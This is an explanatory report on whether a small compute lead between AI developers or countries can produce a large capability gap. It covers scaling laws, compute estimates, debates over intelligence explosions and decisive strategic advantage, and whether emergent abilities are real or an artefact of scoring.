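# When a small compute lead produces a large gap in AI capability

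## What a capability threshold is and why smooth progress can hide one

AI models improve as their developers use more computing power. Scores on broad tests rise gradually, so a developer with somewhat more computing power than a rival can expect a somewhat better model. Individual abilities sometimes improve abruptly. One generation of models may fail at a task nearly every time and the next may complete it nearly every time, at which point people can hand the task over. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model can be put to a new kind of use. When two developers or countries are close together but on opposite sides of a threshold, a small difference in computing power goes with a large difference in what their AI can do.

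### Compute and logarithmic returns

Developers need computing power, or "compute", to train models, run them for users, and carry out research experiments. The final training run behind a released model takes only part of the total. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about half its compute in 2025 for research and development and about half to serve users. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

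Analysts measure the computation used in a training run in FLOP, the arithmetic operations the run performs. They measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) that would supply the same computing power.

A scaling law is an observed regularity between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs. The best-known scaling laws describe a model's error in predicting text, which falls by a roughly constant fraction each time compute grows tenfold. Scores on broad tests follow a related pattern over much of their range, with each tenfold increase in compute buying a roughly equal number of points:

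score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here *a* is a starting level and *b* is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. These returns are logarithmic, so going from 1 unit of compute to 10 adds as many points as going from 10 to 100, although the first step takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90.

One measured value of *b* comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI found that among older models, such as Claude 2 from 2023, accuracy rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula depends only on the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, which this report calls the compute margin. At this rate, a margin of 1.2 gives the leader an advantage of about 1 point, a margin of 2 about 3.6 points, a margin of 3 about 5.7, and a margin of 10 about 12. A one-point lead would be too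 small to distinguish from noise on most tests.

Even this relationship has a kink at around 10²⁴ FLOP. Below that, most models did little or no better than random guessing, and some did worse because they could not handle the question format. Researchers disagree about whether scores start rising suddenly like this because the models really change or because of how the tests are scored.

### How a steady average can hide abrupt changes

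Any single test has a maximum score, and good models soon get close to it. To track progress for longer, Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains how to put separate tests on a common scale without assuming anything about how capability grows with time or compute. A smooth rise in such an index is therefore a finding about the models rather than the result of an assumed growth curve.

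Epoch AI also converts the index back into individual test scores by fitting an S-shaped curve for each test. Some curves are shallow, so scores rise gradually across a wide range of index values. Others are steep, so a model with a slightly higher index value gets a much higher score.

Sudden improvements on individual tasks can add up to smooth overall progress. In a made-up example, suppose we test a series of models, each with twice the compute of the one before, on five tasks of increasing difficulty. The success rate on every task rises from 10% to 90% over a single doubling of compute, but at a different doubling for each task.

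| Compute (units) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task B | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Task C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Task D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Task E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 2% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 98% |

No task in the table improves steadily, but the average gains 18 to 20 points with every doubling of compute. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, the average forms a nearly straight line, which can hide sudden gains on individual tasks. A leader with 8 units of compute and a follower with 4 score 60% and 40% overall, but 90% and 10% on task C.

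With only five tasks, the average moves much faster than it does on real tests. Suppose instead that there are several hundred tasks, with their turning points spread over a far wider range of compute, so that the average gains just 3.6 points per doubling, as on GPQA Diamond. Then roughly 4 tasks in every 100 flip each time compute doubles. A leader with twice the follower's compute would be 3.6 points ahead, which looks close to a tie. That lead would consist almost entirely of a few tasks that the leader's model does dependably and the follower's does not. How much the lead matters would depend on what those tasks are, since they could be obscure quiz questions or could include running a software project without help.

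The overall curve would look the same if all the tasks instead improved together, each by 3.6 points per doubling, but the leader would then be only slightly better at each one. Telling these cases apart requires measuring each task's crossing width, which is the factor by which compute must grow to take a model from mostly failing at the task to mostly succeeding. The crossing width is 2 in the table by construction, but researchers have to measure it for real tasks.

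### Where a threshold can lie

Thresholds can arise in three places, and a jump in one need not produce a jump in the others.

The first is inside the model. A small model might answer addition problems by recalling sums from its training data, while a larger one learns to carry digits. The larger model can then add numbers it has never encountered, because training has produced a mechanism that the small model lacks.

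The second threshold is in how reliably a model completes a task, and it doesn't require anything new to appear inside the model. Finding and repairing a fault in a large program takes many steps, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the result. A slightly better chance of getting each step right compounds over the sequence, so the model can go from rarely completing the task to usually completing it while improving only a little at each step.

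The third is in the consequences of using the model, which depend on its surroundings as much as on the model. Suppose a worker needs 60 minutes to do a job by hand, or 20 minutes to check a model's attempt, and redoes the job by hand whenever the attempt is wrong. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the job takes 20 + 60 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average, so the model saves time only if *p* is above one third. If checking takes 50 minutes, *p* must be above five sixths, or about 83%. A new model that raises the success rate from 75% to 85% would therefore start saving time when checking takes 50 minutes, but it wouldn't change the decision when checking takes 20 minutes, because the old model already saved time.

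Crossing a break-even point does not by itself create a large advantage. At 85%, the second worker's average time is 59 minutes instead of 60. A small lead becomes a large one only if something amplifies it, such as very wide use or a feedback loop.

In the most discussed feedback loop, AI speeds up AI research. A developer with slightly better models could use them to improve its next models faster than its rivals can. In April 2026, Epoch AI's essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* described these gains as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing". It predicted that this would probably change within a few years, and that the capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same.

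### How large compute margins are

Whether a compute lead of 1.2x, 2x or 3x counts as small depends partly on how it compares with existing leads. These range from almost nothing to more than tenfold, depending on what one counts.

The leading American developers have modest margins over one another in compute. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 give OpenAI 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic (which develops the Claude models) 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory about 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. These figures include the compute used to serve customers. They are also quite uncertain, with a 90% interval for Google DeepMind that runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million. Google DeepMind may well have had more compute than OpenAI, but Anthropic almost certainly had less than OpenAI.

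The margin is somewhat different when measured by spending. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI's data collection *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's figure is about 1.25 times Anthropic's, although a full-year plan and a single quarter are not strictly comparable. Anthropic's spending has also been growing faster, at fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold, so this margin may not last.

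The margins between the United States and China are much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share of the number of chips is higher because it relies more on weaker chips. 何 (2026) put that share at about 18% in the Taiwanese news article *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. Smuggling adds uncertainty to these figures. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, and its median figure would be roughly a third of China's total compute.

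Other estimates are similar. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) put the American compute advantage at 9 to 1. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for stricter export controls on chips, cites an estimate of 11 to 1. That estimate assumes the US tightens its restrictions, and Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had one to two orders of magnitude more compute, or 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. He was describing the general situation rather than presenting a measurement.

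The tenfold gap often cited in this debate compares only three companies' compute spending in 2025. Anthropic spent over ten times as much as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI notes that the data on Anthropic come from press reports about the company's finances.

| Leader and follower | Margin | What it measures | Period or date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
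| OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 1.1 | Chips in use | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, Anthropic | 1.5 | Chips in use | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, Meta | 1.75 | Chips in use | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, SpaceXAI | 2.8 | Chips in use | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
| US, China | About 7 | Chips acquired, by computing power | 2022 to 2026 | Epoch AI |
| US, China | 9 | National AI compute | October 2026 | Parrack |
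| Anthropic, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined | Over 10 | Spending on compute | 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Largest US site, Huawei's Horinger site | About 14 | Chips at a single data center | November 2026 | Epoch AI |

None of these figures measures the compute behind a particular model. A side with a tenth of its rival's compute can still match it on a single training run, because even the leaders use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares this to a manufacturer with fewer production lines, which can still make one flagship product but cannot make as many products or try out as many new ones. If a leader with 100 units of compute puts 10 into its largest run, a follower with 10 units could equal that run but would have nothing left for experiments or customers. In practice, MiniMax and Zhipu AI do not do this, and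 spend much more on experiments than on final runs.

Estimates for individual runs are scarce. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its "speculative guesstimate" for OpenAI's earlier o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. The margin is again tenfold, though this figure is very rough.

Which of these margins matters depends on the threshold. If the threshold is whether a model can do a certain task at all, the natural measure is the compute used to train it. If the advantage comes from running thousands of copies of the model, as it might in automated research, total compute matters more.

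### The question to settle

A margin also corresponds to a delay. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a follower's compute grew at that pace and nothing else changed, it would reach the leader's present level after about 2 months for a margin of 1.2, 7 months for a margin of 2, 11 months for a margin of 3, and 23 months for a margin of 10.

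Actual delays have been shorter than the last figure would suggest. Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven, according to Epoch AI. Part of the reason may be that compute leads in training runs were smaller than leads in total compute. Followers can also copy published methods or train on the outputs of stronger models, which is called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively concludes that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

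Suppose a follower has compute *C*, the leader has *m* times as much, and a task flips at compute level *T* for developers using similar methods. Only the leader has crossed the threshold if *T* is above *C* and at most *m* × *C*. For the leader to be dependable while the follower still mostly fails, *m* must also be at least the crossing width. In the five-task example, a margin of 1.2 produces a split of at most about 64% against 36%, while a margin of 2 can produce 90% against 10%. The follower's compute and methods keep improving, and the leader's may improve faster once it has crossed. The question is therefore which thresholds a given margin lets only the leader cross, and for how long.

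## The main views on whether a small compute lead matters

Writers on AI competition disagree about how much a small compute lead matters. Some think it can be decisive, because AI that improves AI could turn a head start of months or even days into a gap that nobody can close. Others think it gives the leader little more than a short time before rivals catch up. Still others accept that abilities appear suddenly as compute grows but doubt that anyone can predict how much compute the next one will need, which makes it hard for a developer to plan on being the only one to reach it.

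Few of these arguments were originally about compute. The older ones concern leads measured in time, and some recent ones concern having about ten times as much compute as a rival. Not everyone who makes these arguments thinks that 1.2 or 2 times as much would be enough.

### A small lead can be decisive

The central concept of this position, a decisive strategic advantage, comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than any human. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading-group guide to the book, summarizes it as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". A project can have such an advantage without choosing to use it.

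Bostrom's standard for a decisive lead is very high. Mateusz notes in *Counter considerations on AI arms races* that the United States failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq although it was far stronger than its opponents. A lead in AI could be enough to win markets or even a war without meeting that standard.

In 1965, before the term existed, the mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism that might produce such an advantage. He argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast this as a question about returns on investment, namely how much further improvement an AI gets when it uses an improvement to improve itself.

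Suppose each unit of improvement yields *k* further units. One initial unit then leads to a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1. The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if *k* is 0.9, and 100 if *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something else stops it.

Yudkowsky's illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, *k* was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. Fermi raised it to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. With *k* roughly 0.6% higher, the reaction would no longer have depended on the delayed neutrons and would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky offered the reactor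 as an example of a feedback process in which a tiny difference in one quantity changes the outcome completely, not as evidence about AI.

Another condition for the leader to pull away is that its improvements don't spread to its rivals. Yudkowsky observed that the most advanced country does not pull away from all the others, because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already learned. Human ancestors did pull away from chimpanzees, because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool.

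Yudkowsky described two extremes. In one, a few secretive projects build AI systems so different that they can't share improvements, and the first project to push *k* above 1 does so with an idea that nobody else has. Its system's abilities then rise sharply late in the process, and a rival that had been seven days behind ends up with far weaker technology. In the other, many similar systems trade improvements freely and no project gets far ahead.

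He leaned toward the first, mainly because he expected the returns to be large enough to outweigh everything else. If some trick led to superintelligence five seconds after its discovery, a rival would be unlikely to find it in those five seconds. But he acknowledged that chess programs had improved faster once their developers shared code, which made the second extreme more plausible to him.

Bostrom compares the top project's lead with the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence. In the past, leading projects have often been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the takeoff lasted only weeks, the leader could finish before the follower began. A longer takeoff could also produce a large gap if it kept accelerating, even with both projects under way at once.

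Suppose the leader's capability doubles in 12 months, again in 6, then in 3, and so on, and the follower goes through the same sequence three months later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.14 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 12 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 24 | 6 | 4 |

The follower is always three months behind, but the leader's advantage grows from 14% to fourfold because progress accelerates. If capability instead kept doubling every 12 months, the same three-month lag would leave the leader 19% ahead indefinitely.

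Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, tried to reach Bostrom's conclusion without a sudden takeoff. He assumed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during that period could have conquered the world. New warships repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete, and he guessed that Germany in 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. If progress were 10 times faster, a 3-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a 0.3-year lead would be enough.

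Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He also thought the leader could stay ahead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using those that others published, so it wouldn't have to out-invent the rest of the world combined. He saw at least a 30% chance that one project would gain a decisive advantage, even in a gradual takeoff.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step in his argument, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A follower that gains access to 30 new ideas a year needs three years to make up a 90-idea deficit, but less than four months if everyone speeds up tenfold. So if a leader makes only a small part of the world's discoveries, its lead in time shrinks almost as fast as progress speeds up.

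The correction can determine whether a lead is large enough to be decisive. Suppose a project starts one year ahead and progress then becomes 100 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated that a decisive advantage at that speed requires a lead of about 0.3 years, or nearly four months. If both projects keep all their discoveries to themselves, the lead stays at one year, which is more than enough. If the project instead stays ahead by a fixed number of ideas, its lead shrinks to about four days, which is too short. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage would be likely if one company did around 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

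None of these arguments includes a specific compute margin, but the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, gives one. It assumes that China will concentrate 10% of the world's advanced AI compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much. It expects China to trail by three to six months through 2028, the period in which it thinks AI will take over AI research.

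On those assumptions, the group says, small differences in how strictly the US enforces its chip controls could decide which country dominates the future. This is among the most direct statements of the view that a small lead can be decisive. The claim depends heavily on timing, because the group also thinks China would be in a strong position if the takeoff came in the 2030s.

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks a compute lead must be larger to matter. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he equates a tenfold compute margin with a lead of one to two years, or half to one full generation of models. China hopes to make up for weaker models by putting AI into robots, drones and factories sooner, but Alexander argues that this would matter little if American models reached superintelligence while Chinese ones were still approaching it. Safety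 rules that added 1 or 2% to training costs would reduce the tenfold margin to about 9.8, a change he considers too small to care about.

Even a brief lead might matter if the leader acted on it at once. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares superintelligence to the early American monopoly on nuclear weapons. A country that expects its rival to catch up next year has a strong incentive to use its advantage now, and the rival has a strong incentive to interfere first.

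Anthropic describes a more gradual way for a lead to grow. A developer with more compute can run more experiments and find more algorithmic improvements, which in turn make its compute go further. This feedback gets stronger as AI models do more of the research. As a rough illustration, suppose that the follower's algorithms become three times as efficient each year, while the leader has 1.2 times the compute and its algorithms improve at a rate 1.2 times as high. If neither learns from the other, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows from 1.2 times to about 1.5 times after one year and 1.9 times after two.

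Anthropic, however, was writing about the American advantage over China, which is much larger than a margin of 1.2. It hopes to turn that advantage into a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also rejects the idea that the contest has a point at which one side wins for good.

The case for a small lead being decisive therefore needs four premises:

1. Beyond some level of ability, AI speeds up its own improvement enough for the gap in capability to widen while the lag stays the same.
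2. A modest compute margin is enough to get the leader to that level first.
3. The leader keeps most of its gains to itself for the weeks or months that follow.
4. The leader can turn its advantage into lasting power before the follower catches up.

If all four premises hold, a modest difference in compute could decide who ends up in control. The second premise has the least support, since most of these writers assume a lead in time.

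### A small lead buys a short delay

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues that before anyone can build a world-changing system, someone can build a slightly worse one that will have almost as large an effect. The strongest system would therefore arrive in a world that its predecessors had already transformed, and the leader's rivals would have something nearly as good.

Christiano expects progress to be fast by ordinary standards. The world economy now doubles about every 25 years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects it to go through a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. He thinks most of the history of technology supports his view and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

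Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds* started a long exchange with Yudkowsky. Christiano considers the gap between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a sudden jump in capability. If an AI just short of the threshold were as useless for science as a chimpanzee, the next one could suddenly transform the world. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability. Developers do try to make each system as useful as possible, so the AI counterpart of a chimpanzee would already be valuable.

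Scale is another obstacle. In a guest contribution to Katja Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The leading developers have since become much larger. For a developer starting with the $50 billion that OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026, the equivalent jump would be 200-fold, which is still huge.

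Christiano conceded that the value of different resources could change abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most important asset in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might then hold 90%. He also conceded, in a passage Kokotajlo quotes in his review, that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts are therefore stronger about companies than about the US or China.

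A very capable AI also doesn't necessarily give its developer much power. Grace points out that different people and organizations might control different copies, as happens with most technologies. A developer usually earns more by selling a useful invention widely than by keeping it to itself. She suggests that a lone inventor of writing would have been unwise to keep it secret in the hope of seizing power.

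In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Lennart Heim focuses on how many copies of a model a country can run rather than on who has the best model. He compares AI systems to remote employees. With roughly ten times China's compute, the US could put about ten times as many of them to work on drug discovery, logistics and AI research. Heim expected China to match American models during 2025 but did not think this would be strategically decisive.

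By Heim's reasoning, if two developers have equally good models, a leader with 1.2 times as much compute gets 1.2 times as many AI workers, and a leader with ten times as much gets ten times as many. The benefit grows in proportion to the lead, with no threshold at which a slightly larger lead matters much more. Heim does think a tenfold advantage would compound over time as AI workers raised productivity across the economy.

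The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that people and institutions determine how quickly AI has an effect. A new method has to become a product, and organizations then have to change how they work before they can benefit from it. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

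If they are right, a follower can catch up while most of the leader's customers are still adapting. If an industry takes five years to reorganize around a new ability, and Chinese models stay seven months behind, their average lag, the American model would be the only one available for about 12% of those five years.

On this view, the value of a lead is roughly the better model's extra benefit per month times the number of months until the follower has an equivalent. Both numbers are small if a slightly worse model is nearly as useful and the follower is close behind.

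However, some uses may not have to wait for institutions. Anthropic argues that within weeks a government could field a new AI capability for finding software vulnerabilities or directing drone swarms. It also notes that the country with the best models may not adopt AI fastest, so China could overcome a modest deficit by deploying its own models more widely.

### Thresholds are real but unpredictable

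Deep Ganguli and colleagues wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can use scaling laws to forecast a model's overall error before they train it, but they can't forecast its particular abilities nearly as well.

One example is three-digit addition by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training) answered about 8% of the problems correctly, and the version with 175 billion answered about 80%. The smooth curve of overall error didn't show where this jump would happen. The larger version had about 13 times as many parameters, so the example is evidence that a large increase in scale can produce a surprising jump in ability. We can't tell from it whether a margin of 1.2 or 2 times would have been enough.

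The paper also explains why developers keep building larger models despite the uncertainty. Overall improvement is predictable enough to justify the investment, even though no one knows exactly what a larger model will be able to do.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use a small lead. Suppose a developer knows only that a threshold lies somewhere in the next thousandfold increase in compute, and is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step. With a compute margin of *m*, the chance that the threshold lies between the two sides' compute levels is log₁₀(*m*)/3. That is less than 3% for a margin of 1.2, 10% for a margin of 2, and 33% for a margin of 10.

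A leader is more likely to be alone past some threshold when there are many of them. If 30 are scattered over the same range, a leader with a margin of 2 can expect to be alone past about three at any given time, and one with a margin of 1.2 past roughly one. But the leader can't choose which, and an ability to solve a certain kind of puzzle is worth much less than an ability to do AI research. A small lead therefore gives a few chances at an important ability, but a sensible planner would not count on getting one.

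Yudkowsky accepts part of this, although he expects a very important threshold. Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate that his reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to do a similar calculation for AI, and that people probably could not know the date of an intelligence explosion in advance.

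Mateusz separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the US can get such an AI soon enough to justify the effort. The first could be true even if the second is false. Nobody knows what self-improving AI requires or where its limits lie, and the longer the project takes, the more luck will affect who finishes first. The attempt could also provoke China into a similar project and leave both countries less safe.

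One response is to build a lead so large that its exact position relative to capability thresholds doesn't matter. In Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028, American developers release models with sudden new abilities, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. A lead of a year or more would span many thresholds, including ones nobody predicted. But this argument depends on a large lead, so a developer that is 20% ahead can take little reassurance from it.

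### The questions that divide them

Four questions account for most of the disagreement.

1. Are the jumps real? Ganguli and colleagues treat sudden abilities as a fact about models. If the jumps come mostly from how researchers score the tests, developers could measure the gradual improvement underneath and see a threshold coming, although reliability on long tasks might still rise quite suddenly.

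2. How wide are the crossings? The AI Futures Project attaches great importance to a margin of 1.5 to 2, while Alexander has a margin of 10 in mind. If the typical crossing width is 10, a leader with a margin of 1.5 will be only somewhat more reliable than its follower. If it is 1.5, the same leader can sometimes have a dependable tool that its follower lacks.

3. Does crossing speed up further progress? Yudkowsky and Bostrom need it to, and in the example of two projects three months apart, this alone separates a lasting 19% advantage from a fourfold one that is still growing. Christiano also expects AI to accelerate research, but he thinks the acceleration will begin with weaker systems that many developers have. The answer depends on how much additional progress each round of automated research produces.

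4. Does the gap last long enough to use? A lead of three months might be ample time to exploit a software flaw and far too little to reorganize an industry. It also matters how quickly the follower can copy the leader's methods or train on its outputs, because Kokotajlo's correction implies that shared progress can reduce a lead of a year to a few days.

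## Whether sudden new abilities are real or produced by the scoring

A small compute lead can produce a large gap in ability only if some abilities improve steeply over a narrow range of compute. By 2022, researchers had published dozens of graphs that seemed to show this, with small models doing no better than chance at a task and a larger model doing well. A group at Stanford University replied in 2023 that the steep rise often came from how researchers scored the answers, while the models had been improving gradually. Later experiments support parts of both positions.

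### The original evidence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. By their definition, nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. A graph of score against training compute stays flat at chance level, then rises steeply.

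The examples come from many earlier papers. For each ability, the table gives the smallest model that showed it, among those the original researchers tested.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using written working to add 8-digit numbers | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Using written reasoning to solve math word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
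| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully when a question invites a falsehood | Gopher | 280 billion | 5 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last example had already misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance on that test, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be the reason. PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

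These figures depend on which models happened to exist. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and the largest took almost nine times as much compute to train as the middle one. That gap is too wide to show whether an ability arrived gradually or all at once. Wei and colleagues also stressed that better training data can lower the compute at which an ability appears.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" anticipated the main objection, that strict scoring could hide gradual progress. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, small models' prediction error fell with size while their scores stayed near chance. The paper called this explanation incomplete, partly because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options.

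### How strict scoring can create a jump

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose the right answer to a question is *L* tokens long. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets one point if all *L* tokens are right and nothing otherwise. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* how this scoring can make steady progress look like a jump.

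They began with a scaling law in which a model's loss per token, a measure of its prediction error, falls smoothly as its number of parameters *N* grows:

loss = (*N* / *c*)^α

Here *c* is a constant and α is a negative number. The chance of getting a single token right is then

*p* = e^(−loss)

If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of getting all *L* tokens right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

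exact-match score ≈ *p*^*L* = e^(−*L* × loss)

In the made-up example below, the loss starts at 1.6 and falls to a quarter of its previous value with each tenfold increase in size.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | One token right | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
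| 1,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 88% | 61% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 99% | 97% | 88% |

A researcher who looked only at 20-token answers would see two models fail completely, a third get 14% and a fourth get 61%. But the chance of getting one token right more than tripled from the first failing model to the second. Small tests make this kind of progress even harder to see. A model with a true score of 0.03% would probably get nothing right on a test with 1,000 questions, so it would look the same as a model that can't do the task at all.

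In this example, longer answers delay the rise without making it steeper. The 20-token column is the 5-token column moved down one row, because making the answer four times as long cancels out a fourfold fall in loss. The amount of compute the rise takes depends on how fast the loss falls.

GPT-3's jump on three-digit addition, from 8% with 13 billion parameters to 80% with 175 billion, fits the scoring explanation fairly well. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) also gives a score of 1% for a model with 6 billion. If a correct answer needs three correct digits and the mistakes are independent, the chances of getting each digit right are about 22%, 43% and 93%, from the smallest model to the largest. Whole-answer accuracy then speeds up from about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size to about 19, while the estimated single-digit accuracy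 slows from about 19 points per doubling to about 13. This is only a rough check, since GPT-3 doesn't necessarily treat each digit as a separate token.

Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. A model gets the point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If a wrong option stays at 35%, the right one can rise from 10% to 30% without changing the score. A further rise to 40% earns the full point.

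Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When the answers had four or five digits, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same answers by counting the token additions, deletions and changes needed to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers added more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match.

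The researchers also examined the jumps reported by others on BIG-Bench. If the models really changed suddenly, the jumps should appear under most reasonable measures, but at most 5 of the 39 preferred measures showed any sign of them. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, had labeled as emergent. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two measures. The researchers tested the effect of scoring more directly on Google's LaMDA models, whose multiple-choice answers were public. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the squared error in the probabilities a model gives to the options.

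Finally, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they counted only the pictures reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly. This shows that scoring can produce a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

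Schaeffer and colleagues said that language models might still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was more confident in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, where he said that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming."

### Why the strict score can still matter

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict score is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does little to show whether the model can add. The same applies to a program that must run or a proof that must be valid.

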